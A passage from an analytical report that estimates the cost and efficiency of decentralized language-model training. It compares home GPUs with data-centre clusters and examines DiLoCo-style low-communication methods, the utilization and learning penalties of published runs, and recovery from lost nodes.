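| RTX 4090, American home | 1.09 | $0.20 |
| RTX 4090, German home | 1.09 | $0.49 |
| RTX 5090, American home | 1.03 | $0.18 |
| RTX 5090, German home | 1.03 | $0.46 |
| H100, data centre | 0.39 | $0.03 |

The American household pays about six times as much as the data centre for the same peak compute, and the German household pays about fifteen times as much. Heat from the GPUs would narrow the gap in cold months by reducing heating bills and widen it in hot months by adding to air conditioning costs.

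Older cards use more electricity per FLOP. The RTX 3090, from 2020, has a training peak of 71 trillion operations a second and draws up to 350 watts. On the same assumptions, its electricity costs 39 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP in the United States and 97 cents in Germany. The German figure is higher than the full price of renting an H100 for the same number of peak FLOP.

In *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*, Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about energy. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters for 100 steps on each of three devices. An Apple laptop used 2 watt-hours, a smartphone used 9.75, and an Nvidia A5000, standing in for a cloud GPU, used 15.3. With a model ten times larger, four laptops used 27 watt-hours and the A5000 used 152.

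But the A5000 was doing very little computation for the energy it used. By the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller job took about 6 × 10^14 FLOP. The A5000 used about 25 kilowatt-hours per 10^18 FLOP, and the laptop used about 3.3. An H100 in the reference cluster uses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours per 10^18 useful FLOP, including cooling. The laptop was much more efficient than the poorly used A5000, but it needed about three times as much energy per FLOP as a well-run cluster. Xue and colleagues' measurements show that small jobs can waste energy on large chips, but they don't apply to the large runs that decentralized projects hope to match.

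### A bought card and an idle one

An H100 in a data centre is bought for AI work, so its purchase price belongs in the cost of training. A gaming card may have been bought for games, and if its owner would keep it anyway, the cost of training on it excludes the purchase price and includes only the extra electricity, wear and trouble for the owner. Xue and colleagues apply the same reasoning to carbon emissions. Manufacturing accounts for more than 80 per cent of a phone's lifetime emissions, and training on an idle phone doesn't cause those emissions again.

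The cost of joining a training run includes the card if the participant has to buy one, and gaming cards have become expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but its lowest American price had reached $3,899, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure as AI Memory Demand Pushes Graphics Cards* (2026). The Next Web reports that one Asus version cost $4,982. AI data centres are buying so much memory that cards needing the same kinds of parts now cost more, so the growth of large clusters also raises the cost of training at home. A complete computer can be the better buy; Windows Central (2026) found one with an RTX 5090 for about $4,390.

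The next table is based on that computer. The bought machine is assumed to last four years, with the same rates of use and interest as the owned H100, and its cost includes 3 cents an hour for the owner's trouble. The idle machine's cost includes no purchase price, but it includes the same 3 cents plus 2 cents an hour for extra wear. The figures for trouble and wear are assumptions, as is the use of the American purchase price for Germany.

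| | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost per 10^18 peak FLOP | Share of peak needed to match a cluster renter ($2.30) | Share of peak needed to match a cluster owner ($1.11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented H100, reference cluster | $2.88 | $0.81 | 35% | 73% |
| Owned H100, low case | $1.60 | $0.45 | 20% | 40% |
| RTX 5090 bought for training, United States | $0.33 | $0.44 | 19% | 40% |
| RTX 5090 bought for training, Germany | $0.54 | $0.72 | 31% | 65% |
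| Idle RTX 5090, United States | $0.19 | $0.25 | 11% | 23% |
| Idle RTX 5090, Germany | $0.40 | $0.53 | 23% | 48% |

The last two columns give the share of peak FLOP that must be useful for the cost per useful FLOP to equal the cluster's. The reference cluster achieves 35 per cent. An idle American card would match the cluster's cost at 11 per cent, so its useful output per peak FLOP could be 69 per cent lower than the cluster's before it lost its cost advantage. An idle German card's could be about 35 per cent lower. Both figures exclude validators, coordination and other overhead, which would reduce the margin.

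Competing with a company that owns its cluster is much harder. The American card would need to turn 23 per cent of its peak compute into useful work. The German card would need to reach 48 per cent, which is more than Meta achieved with Llama 3 in a purpose-built cluster.

A peak FLOP costs about as much on the bought American computer as on an H100 owned for six years, even though the H100's cost includes a building, staff and a fast network. But this depends on running the American computer almost all day for four years. If it trains for only eight hours a day, the cost rises to 80 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP, nearly the same as renting in the reference cluster.

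### How free is an idle card?

The 19 cents an hour for an idle card leaves out the opportunity cost. An owner who turns down a paying renter gives up most of the 72 cents an hour that an RTX 5090 typically rents for.

Many owners can't find a renter for every hour. In early November Sarı found that at least 57 per cent of RTX 4090 listings and 35 per cent of RTX 5090 listings were available. Those percentages count catalogue entries rather than cards, but they suggest that a good deal of gaming hardware was idle. The cost of an idle hour therefore lies between the owner's expenses and the rental price. A small project can recruit the owners who ask for little. As it grows, it has to offer more to attract others, and its average price rises towards the market rate, where the price advantage disappears.

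Data-centre chips are also sometimes idle, and an idle H100 is much cheaper to run per FLOP than an idle gaming card. Its electricity costs 11 cents an hour, or 3 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP, compared with 18 cents per 10^18 for an RTX 5090 in an American home. Providers can charge far more than that when demand is high, which is why interruptible H100s cost around $2 an hour in autumn 2026. In a glut, the price could fall so far that home computers would have trouble competing even if their owners charged only for electricity.

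Idle gaming hardware is therefore most useful to projects whose participants have a reason to contribute besides rental income, as SETI@home's volunteers did.

### What a home computer can contribute

A low price only helps if the card has enough memory to train the model. Hugging Face's estimate works out to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, an RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes can train one of at most 2 billion. The practical limit is lower because intermediate results also take up memory, although developers can save some memory by storing data more compactly or recomputing results instead of storing them.

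A single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 35 RTX 5090s, compared with 14 H100s. The H100s would fit in two servers, while the gaming cards would be spread across 35 homes.

A consumer device's output also depends on how many hours a day it is available. Xue and colleagues report that people typically use their phones for 3–6 hours a day, which leaves them idle at least 75 per cent of the time. A gaming computer may be unused for just as long, but its owner might switch it off, object to the noise or offer it only at night. If each card is available eight hours a day, it takes about 14 RTX 5090s to match the daily peak output of one H100 running continuously. Matching the 16,384 H100s of Meta's Llama 3 run would take about 232,000 RTX 5090s, before any other losses.

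Real participants would bring a mixture of GPUs. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai et al., 2026) describes a group in which one site has two older V100s, another a single RTX 4090 and a third a bank of A100s. Luo and colleagues give faster GPUs larger batches so that they don't have to wait for the slower ones. Differences in number formats can still cause silent errors when the machines combine their gradients, and software that works at one site may fail at another.

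*FusionAI* (Tang et al., 2023) estimated that 50 RTX 3080 gaming cards could match the throughput of four H100s, which cost far more. By Nvidia's specifications, the 50 cards have only about three-quarters of the H100s' combined peak training throughput, so they would have to run closer to their peak than the H100s do. The cards alone would draw 16 kilowatts, compared with 5.6 for the H100s including their servers and cooling. At the electricity prices assumed here, the cards would cost $2.88 an hour to power in American homes, and the H100s 45 cents in a data centre. Each RTX 3080 also has just 10 gigabytes of memory. The estimate made a reasonable case for using cards that people already owned, but it wasn't a full comparison of costs.

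A home internet connection may limit a node more than its GPU does. Uploads are often much slower than downloads, and a node has to upload its results before the others can use them. At the 60 megabits a second that Epoch AI assumes for a home upload, sending the full 16-bit gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model takes about nine minutes.

Many home and university networks also block incoming connections, so nodes often can't contact each other directly. Luo and colleagues instead have every node open an outgoing connection to a central cloud server. The server makes joining much easier, but the sponsor has to pay for it and its network traffic, even when all the computing is free.

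## How much do slow links cost in idle time and in poorer learning?

How long a node waits for the network depends on the size of the model, the number format and the speed of the link:

synchronization time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that each update of a 671-billion-parameter model would take eight days over connections of 60 million bits a second. Sending 32 bits for every parameter takes about four days, and the estimate doubles that because each node both sends and receives a full set of values. On the same connections, nodes could exchange full gradients within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

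A developer can exchange updates less often, make them smaller, or keep training while they are being sent. Each raises the share of time spent computing, a, but can lower learning efficiency, s.

### How low-communication training works

Most of the large runs over the internet build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the method step by step:

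1. Every node starts the round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. These inner steps normally use AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, because the nodes will use it like a gradient even though it sums up H steps of movement.
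4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the copy from the start of the round. This outer step uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates.
6. Every node takes the updated copy and starts the next round.

With H at 100, the nodes exchange updates a hundredth as often as in ordinary data parallelism. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them often produces a slightly worse model than synchronizing at every step.

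Quantization makes each exchange smaller by storing every value in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit values, a quarter the size of 32-bit ones, and a later version of DiLoCo sends 4-bit values.

Sparsification goes further by leaving most values out. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) presents SparseLoCo, which divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the largest few from each. The node keeps the rest and adds them to its next pseudo-gradient, a technique called error feedback. If a parameter moves slightly in the same direction every round, these small changes add up until they are large enough to send.

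How well the model learns depends heavily on which values the nodes send. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight nodes that sent about 3 per cent of the values after every 15 steps. The model's loss, its prediction error on text it hasn't seen, was 2.70 when nodes sent the largest values and 2.98 when they sent random ones. Ordinary DiLoCo reached 2.76 with messages about 30 times as large. SparseLoCo may do better because error feedback takes the place of DiLoCo's momentum. Simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo's momentum made the model much worse.

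### Training while updates travel

Nodes can also keep training during an exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, where they send different parts of the model at different times. Epoch AI estimates that combining this method with 4-bit values reduces the bandwidth requirement about a hundredfold.

On a very slow link, overlapping communication with training isn't enough to keep the GPUs busy. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-billion-parameter model trained at three sites connected at 1 gigabit a second. One full exchange takes 1.18 hours, but 500 inner steps of one second each take only about eight minutes. Even if the GPUs ran those steps during the exchange, they would be idle for more than an hour per round.

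Qi and colleagues at China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs tested a combination of methods on a 107-billion-parameter model, using 160 GPUs and limiting the links between servers to 1 gigabit a second.

| Method | Tokens per second | Loss after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full synchronization at every step | 10.4 | 3.90 |
| DiLoCoX without adaptive compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 2,197 | 4.15 |
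| Full DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |

In DiLoCoX, overlapping communication with computation made training 70 per cent faster but raised the loss by 0.05 because each node worked from updates one round out of date. The advertised 357-fold speed-up is relative to full synchronization over the same slow links, so it doesn't measure how DiLoCoX compares with a cluster that has fast links. At 3,728 tokens a second, the 160 A800 GPUs achieved about 5 per cent of their 16-bit peak (calculated).

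A gap of 0.30 is large, although Qi and colleagues call the loss in quality "negligible". In Charles and colleagues' experiments, a gap of 0.24 separated a 2.4-billion-parameter model from a 10-billion-parameter one that took about 17 times as much compute. This comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different data and Qi and colleagues' run was short.

### Splitting one copy between nodes

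DiLoCo normally requires each node to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. SWARM instead uses pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different nodes.

Passing intermediate results between nodes takes a lot of bandwidth. In a model with layers 8,192 values wide, the 16-bit results for a text of 2,048 tokens come to 268 million bits. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second needs about 4.5 seconds to send them, and the backward pass needs a similar transfer in the other direction. Nodes spend a smaller share of their time communicating when the model is larger, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the message but quadruples the computation.

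Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, makes the messages up to 100 times smaller by restricting the intermediate results to a small set of patterns. At best, this would cut the 4.5 seconds to less than 0.05 seconds. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to very long texts, with different nodes processing different parts of the same text. The paper reports more than 95 per cent compression, and that nodes on 300-megabit links learned as fast as a system with 100-gigabit links. If both used the same GPUs, the product u × a × s would be the same on both systems. But Ramasinghe and colleagues work for Pluralis and tested models only up to the billion-parameter scale.

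Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, split a mixture-of-experts model differently, with each node storing all the experts but training only some of them. For a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate GPUs, this lowered the memory requirement from 55 to 35 gigabytes per GPU and reduced communication by a third. It also makes learning less effective, because a token that goes to an expert the node isn't training doesn't improve that expert. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by merging similar experts early in training.

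*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It splits each copy of the model into stages and uses SparseLoCo to synchronize each stage across the copies, so a pool can include machines of different sizes.

### How much time nodes spend computing

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the timing of their own run and two others:

| | INTELLECT-1 | SparseLoCo test | Covenant-72B |
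|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 8 billion | 72 billion |
| Nodes | about 14 | 15 | 20 |
| GPUs per node | 8 H100s | 8 H200s | 8 B200s |
| Steps per round | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Synchronization time per round | 8.3 minutes | 12 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Computing-time share, a | 82% | 96% | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B spent a much smaller share of its time waiting than INTELLECT-1, even though its model was seven times larger and its nodes exchanged updates after fewer steps, mainly because it compressed the updates far more. Each node sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter, compared with 8 for INTELLECT-1.

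Without such heavy compression, even rare exchanges need a fast link. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model like Meta's largest Llama 3. Keeping the GPUs computing 95 per cent of the time took about 324 gigabits a second with ordinary data parallelism, 34 with DiLoCo when nodes exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 13 when they exchanged them every 300. A company that links its own campuses with dedicated fibre could plausibly supply that. A home connection would leave the GPUs idle most of the time even if DiLoCo exchanged updates every 300 steps, because keeping them busy half the time takes 700 megabits a second.

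### Why 94.5 per cent isn't the utilization

Lidin and colleagues call the 94.5 per cent "compute utilization", which is easy to confuse with MFU. It measures only the share of each round that the schedule sets aside for computing, which is a in the cost formula. The published figures are enough to calculate the MFU, u, as well:

- A node processes 192 texts of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens per round.
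- At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 5.15 × 10^18 FLOP.
- Eight GPUs do this in 1,200 seconds, so each averages 5.36 × 10^14 FLOP a second.
- The B200's 16-bit peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second, which makes u about 24 per cent.

The standard estimate leaves out the arithmetic that compares tokens with each other. The fuller formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) raises the result to just under 25 per cent. But the run's totals imply about 10 per cent fewer tokens per node than the nominal schedule, which would lower the estimate to about 21 per cent.

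Covenant-72B's nodes averaged about 22.5 per cent of peak over the whole round, which is 24 per cent multiplied by the share of time they spent computing. The H100 reference cluster achieves 35 per cent. Without any waiting for synchronization, the nodes would still have reached only 24 per cent, so about nine-tenths of the gap arises during the 20-minute computing window, when they aren't exchanging updates.

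Some of the loss in that window may still come from coordination, because the window has a fixed length and a node that finishes its 30 steps early has to wait. Fitting a whole copy of the model on one server, at 16 bytes per parameter, also takes up about 1,160 of the roughly 1,440 gigabytes of memory on eight B200s. GPUs that are short of memory have to process smaller batches or repeat calculations, and both lower MFU.

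But many ordinary training runs have low utilization too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for steady training on B300s, and 18 per cent including slow periods after restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median utilization of about 19–21 per cent for two small language models trained on H100s in a Spanish supercomputer with a fast internal network. Covenant-72B's 24 per cent is well below Meta's roughly 40 per cent, but slightly above the figures for these runs.

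The Beam figure also casts doubt on the estimate of $2.19 per 10^18 useful FLOP for a B200 cluster, which assumed that B200s reach the same utilization as H100s. At 18 per cent of peak and the same rental price, the cost would be about $4.27. A B200 pool should be compared with B200 clusters, but the developers using those clusters publish much less about their utilization than Meta did about that of its H100s.

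By the same arithmetic, 20 nodes deliver about 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second in total. Epoch AI estimated 9 × 10^17 for this network in late 2025, which is more than twice the 16-bit peak of 160 B200s. Unless far more machines were taking part then, the network's throughput was closer to 1/3,500 of a frontier data centre's than to 1/300.

### Do the 70 seconds add up?

Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged updates through online storage. Each node uploaded its compressed update once and then downloaded everyone else's. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each update was about 2 gigabytes.

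Lidin and colleagues assume that no node uploads faster than 110 megabits a second or downloads faster than 500. At those speeds, a node needs about 145 seconds just to upload its own update, about twice the reported total of 70 seconds. Downloading the other 19 updates, about 38 gigabytes, takes another ten minutes. Finishing that download in 70 seconds would require about 4.3 gigabits a second, or about 3.6 with the run's average of 16.9 contributing nodes.

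The SparseLoCo test on the 8-billion-parameter model has the same problem. If it used the same compression, the upload would take about 16 seconds and the download 49, but the reported synchronization time is 12 seconds.

Lidin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The speeds may have been meant in megabytes, which are eight times larger than megabits. At 500 megabytes a second, the downloads would take about 76 seconds for Covenant-72B and 6 for the smaller model, roughly in line with the reported times. Or the nodes may have had much faster connections than the stated limits. Servers with eight B200s are probably in data centres, where several gigabits a second would not be unusual.

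Either way, 94.5 per cent is not good evidence of what nodes can achieve on 500-megabit connections. If the stated speeds were correct, synchronization would take 10 to 12.5 minutes, depending on how much uploads and downloads overlapped, and *a* would be 62–66 per cent.

The amount each node downloads also grows with the number of nodes. If the 70 seconds increased in proportion, 100 nodes would need about six minutes per round, which would lower a to 77 per cent. With 1,000 nodes, synchronization would take about an hour, which would lower a to 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1's method avoids this growth because its nodes add the updates together as they pass them on, so the total stays the same size however many nodes contribute. By this calculation, beyond about 74 nodes each SparseLoCo node would download more than it would with INTELLECT-1's 8-bit method. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that nodes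 could also combine sparse updates as they pass them on. The saving would depend on how often different nodes choose the same values to send.

### What the model fails to learn

Waiting time is easy to measure. To measure s, a developer has to train the same model on the same data twice, once in the usual way and once with the distributed method.

Charles and colleagues compared ordinary training with training one to eight copies of a model that synchronized every 30 steps, using models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They tuned the settings separately for each method up to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the settings for the two largest models from the smaller ones. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, it was slightly lower than with ordinary training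 from 2.4 billion parameters up.

Even a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. In the ordinary runs, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 10 per cent. Sarfi and colleagues' two ordinary runs give almost the same rate, 11 per cent. These rates make it possible to convert the losses into the compute each distributed run needs, relative to ordinary training, for the same loss:

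| Study and method | Parameters | Copies | Steps per round | Loss, ordinary | Loss, distributed | Compute needed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 550 million | 8 | 30 | 2.653 | 2.698 | 1.4× |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | 2.326 | 2.351 | 1.25× |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | 2.090 | 2.096 | 1.06× |
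| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | 2.090 | 2.086 | 0.96× |
| Sarfi and colleagues, SparseLoCo | 512 million | 8 | 50 | 2.69 | 2.78 | 1.9× |
| Sarfi and colleagues, SparseLoCo | 512 million | 32 | 50 | 2.69 | 2.88 | 3.8× |
| Sarfi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 512 million | 32 | 50 | 2.69 | 2.93 | 5.3× |
| Sarfi and colleagues, SparseLoCo | 2 billion | 16 | 50 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 1.2× |

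The SparseLoCo rows use the best result at any level of compression, so they are somewhat optimistic.

For two large campuses, the penalty is close to zero. A single cluster can use DiLoCo's outer step too, and when Charles and colleagues tried this, it beat ordinary training at every model size. At 10 billion parameters it did exactly as well as two copies, so the 0.96 doesn't mean that splitting a model between two sites saves compute. A well-run cluster would use the better method, which makes it the fairer baseline for s. Against that baseline, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model need about 1.36 times as much compute, so s is about 0.74.

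### From 8 copies to 10,000

Epoch AI infers from the same study that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much compute. If every further eightfold increase in copies also multiplied compute by 1.5, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much as a cluster. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. Charles and colleagues' own formula for loss as a function of model size and number of copies gives about 1.6 times for eight copies and 9 times for 10,000 (calculated).

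Neither estimate accounts for the penalty shrinking as models grow. In Charles and colleagues' combined formula, the penalty depends only on the number of copies. The separate curves they fitted for each number of copies are much more optimistic, and imply that four copies should match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and eight copies at about 10 billion.

The larger experiments don't fully support that optimism either. According to the separate curves, training four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model should have given about 0.35 per cent lower loss than ordinary training, but it gave 0.29 per cent higher loss. The extra compute needed with four copies fell steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters and then stayed at roughly 6 per cent, although better tuning might have lowered it. Charles and colleagues did not report an eight-copy run above 2.4 billion parameters.

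The SparseLoCo experiments test Epoch AI's rule with more copies. The rule predicts a compute penalty of about 1.7 times for 16 copies and 2 times for 32. At 2 billion parameters, SparseLoCo needed only about 1.2 times as much compute with 16 copies. At 512 million parameters, DiLoCo with 32 copies needed 5.3 times as much, nearly the penalty that Epoch AI predicts for 10,000 copies. These runs synchronized less often than those of Charles and colleagues, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the number of copies a run can use efficiently clearly depends on the size of the model, so a single multiplier for 10,000 nodes isn't reliable.

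Batch size creates another problem at that scale. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows with roughly the cube root of the number of copies. Extrapolating to 10,000 copies, the batch would be about 23 times as large as for one copy, which leaves very little data for each copy in each step. If each copy instead used the same batch size and 30 steps per round as in Covenant-72B, one round would use 118 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would then last for only 125 rounds, compared with more than 6,000 in Covenant-72B's training.

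A pool of 10,000 machines can train a small number of copies of the model if each group of machines shares one copy, as with SWARM and Pluralis's methods. But the machines in each group then have to communicate at every step.

A better optimizer could also reduce the penalty. MuLoCo replaces AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, for the inner steps. But a single cluster can also use Muon, so s would rise only if Muon helped decentralized training more than it helped the cluster.

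These experiments put s between roughly 0.74 and 0.85 for 8 to 16 data-centre nodes and a model of about 2 billion parameters. Larger models may do better. Estimating s for hundreds of copies would require extrapolation.

### Why Covenant-72B's test scores don't measure s

Covenant-72B is far larger than any model in these controlled tests, and its scores look encouraging. Lidin and colleagues compare it with two models trained in ordinary clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2.

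| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute in FLOP (calculated) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
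| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 on MMLU with 57 per cent of the compute. Taken at face value, that would make s about 1.75, meaning that slow links helped the model learn. But it did worse than both comparison models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which would suggest the opposite.

Differences in training data can easily account for gaps this large. For the last 1.3 per cent of its training, Covenant-72B switched to higher-quality data that included mathematics, code and written instructions. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, which moved it from below both cluster models to above them. Llama 2 is also an older model trained on different data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", and Sarfi and colleagues say that training a matching 72-billion-parameter model in a cluster was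 not practical.

Epoch AI's argument that the quality loss is modest has a similar weakness. Epoch AI finds that INTELLECT-1 scores about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute to train. But Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming, and the two models had different training data.

Covenant-72B's nodes sent only 1.56 per cent of the values, which gives some reason to expect a learning penalty. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with the 512-million-parameter model, 16 copies and 50 steps per round, sending 1.56 per cent gave a loss of 2.92, compared with 2.80 when nodes sent 12.5 per cent. The penalty may be smaller for Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and synchronized every 30 steps. Fewer nodes took part than expected, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule, and progress later stalled until they made the outer steps smaller.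 The network also did not use every contribution it received, which affects k.

### Waiting less or learning more

The best number of steps between exchanges depends on both the link and the model. INTELLECT-1's links made long rounds hard to avoid. If it had synchronized every 30 steps, as Covenant-72B did, and each exchange had still taken 8.3 minutes, *a* would have fallen from 82 to 58 per cent.

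The next table combines Covenant-72B's timing of 40 seconds per step with SparseLoCo's learning results on the 512-million-parameter model, where eight copies each sent about 3 per cent of the values. The two sets of figures come from different runs, so the table illustrates the trade-off and doesn't estimate Covenant-72B's efficiency.

| | 15 steps per round | 50 steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency, s | 0.93 | 0.37 |
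| a, if an exchange takes 70 seconds | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| a × s | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| a, if an exchange takes 10 minutes | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| a × s | 0.46 | 0.28 |

With the longer rounds, the GPUs are busier but produce less useful work, even when an exchange takes ten minutes.

Charles and colleagues tested up to 300 steps per round and found that lengthening the rounds raised the loss less in larger models. For a large model on a few well-connected nodes, longer rounds may raise the loss very little. They raise it most for small models on many nodes, but frequent exchanges over home connections would leave the GPUs idle much of the time.

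## What do unreliable and dishonest nodes add to the bill?

A node that drops out mid-run wastes time, because other nodes may have to wait for it and GPUs may have to repeat calculations. If crash losses count as lost computing time, as they did for clusters, this lowers the computing-time share, a. A node that submits fake results lowers the kept share, k, because the network has to repeat or discard some work. The validators that catch fake results add to overhead, o. A network may also keep spare nodes as replacements. If they train but their updates aren't used, that also lowers k.

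### Recovering from a lost node

The damage from losing a node depends on what it stored. In most low-communication training, every node has a whole copy of the model, so the others can continue and lose only the missing node's work in the current round. For Covenant-72B, that is at most 20 minutes on eight GPUs, or 2.7 GPU-hours. A replacement must first download the model, which is 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and takes about 38 minutes at 500 megabits a second.

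In pipeline parallelism, when a node is lost, the others can't work without its layers. *ShuntServe* (2026) describes the same problem for trained models running on interruptible machines.

A developer can restart a broken pipeline from a checkpoint, but moving the checkpoint takes time. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose checkpoint, including optimizer state, is 180 gigabytes. Uploading it at 1 gigabit a second would take 24 minutes. The paper recommends fetching as much of the checkpoint as possible from surviving nodes, because links between training nodes in a cloud are typically about ten times as fast as links to storage.

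Alternatively, several nodes can hold the same layers, so if one fails, the system can reroute its work to another. This avoids most restarts, but the developer has to pay for enough nodes to cover every part of the model.

Over the internet, a broken connection can look like a lost node, so Luo and colleagues design for links that fail routinely. Nodes that drop out can download the current model from the central server and rejoin. The server also accepts updates as they arrive, so no node waits for the slowest one. But some updates are then based on an outdated copy of the model, and large models learn noticeably worse once the delay exceeds a few steps. Less waiting raises a, but the outdated updates lower s.

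### What experiments on interruptible machines saved

The best measurements come from interruptible cloud machines. These measurements are several years old, so their prices are out of date, but they show how much of a discount remains after accounting for interruptions.

*Varuna* (Athlur, Saran and colleagues, 2021) trained models on up to 300 low-priority V100 GPUs in one region of Microsoft's cloud. These cost four to five times less than dedicated GPUs. When machines disappeared, the software changed the number of pipeline stages and model copies to suit those that remained.

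When both ran Varuna on a 20-billion-parameter model, cheap GPUs delivered 3.1 to 3.9 times as much training per dollar as a specialized cluster (calculated). Each cheap GPU processed 0.2 examples a second, 78 per cent of the 0.257 processed by each cluster GPU. Varuna's headline figure of 5.85 times as much training per dollar comes from a comparison in which the cluster ran different, slower software.

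The finish time could be hard to predict even when the price per example was low. Over 60 hours of training a smaller model, the speed of each GPU varied by only 15 per cent, but the total speed varied fivefold as machines joined and left.

*Bamboo* (Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports much harsher conditions on Amazon's cloud, where the team lost 8–12 per cent of its machines in an average hour. On 64 machines with ordinary checkpoints, restarting and repeating lost work took 77 per cent of the time.

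In Bamboo, each node also runs the forward pass for its neighbour's layers, partly while it would otherwise be waiting, so it already has most of what it needs to take over if the neighbour drops out. Machines in the same data-centre zone often drop out together, so Bamboo puts neighbours in different zones. Bamboo raised the share of time spent on training to 84 per cent, but it required 1.5 times as many nodes per pipeline, and the extra calculations made each step about 20 per cent slower for BERT, a language model.

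The paper's evaluation found 1.95 times as much training per dollar as on uninterrupted machines, but its abstract gives a 2.4-fold cost reduction and its introduction 3.6-fold. The 3.6-fold figure is hard to believe, because Bamboo's machines were only 3.3 times cheaper and did less training per hour. The 1.95 figure implies that a machine-hour on Bamboo produced about 58 per cent as much training as an uninterrupted one (calculated).

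These losses make the smaller discounts of autumn 2026 much less attractive. An interruptible H100 cost an estimated $2.11 an hour, while neoclouds charged $2.74 for an uninterrupted hour. The interruptible price is equivalent to $2.71 per uninterrupted hour at Varuna's relative speed and $3.61 with Bamboo's losses. A developer would therefore save almost nothing in the better case and pay about a third more in the worse one, unless newer software or fewer interruptions reduced the losses.

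*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) used rerouting on 400 interruptible T4s, a slower type of data-centre GPU. Each node sends its output to any available node that holds the next layers, favouring faster ones. Every five minutes, a node can also move from a part of the pipeline with spare capacity to an overloaded one.

Ryabinin and colleagues simulated moving nodes between parts of the pipeline, using a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving. Without the moves, the pipeline averaged 82.7 per cent of its best possible speed, but only 45.4 per cent in the final hour, because the losses had left some parts short of nodes. With the moves, it averaged 95.8 per cent. Those percentages exclude delays from slow links. With an ordinary model design, T4 GPUs reached only 46 per cent of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, and faster A100s only 32 per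 cent.

### Cheaper recovery since 2025

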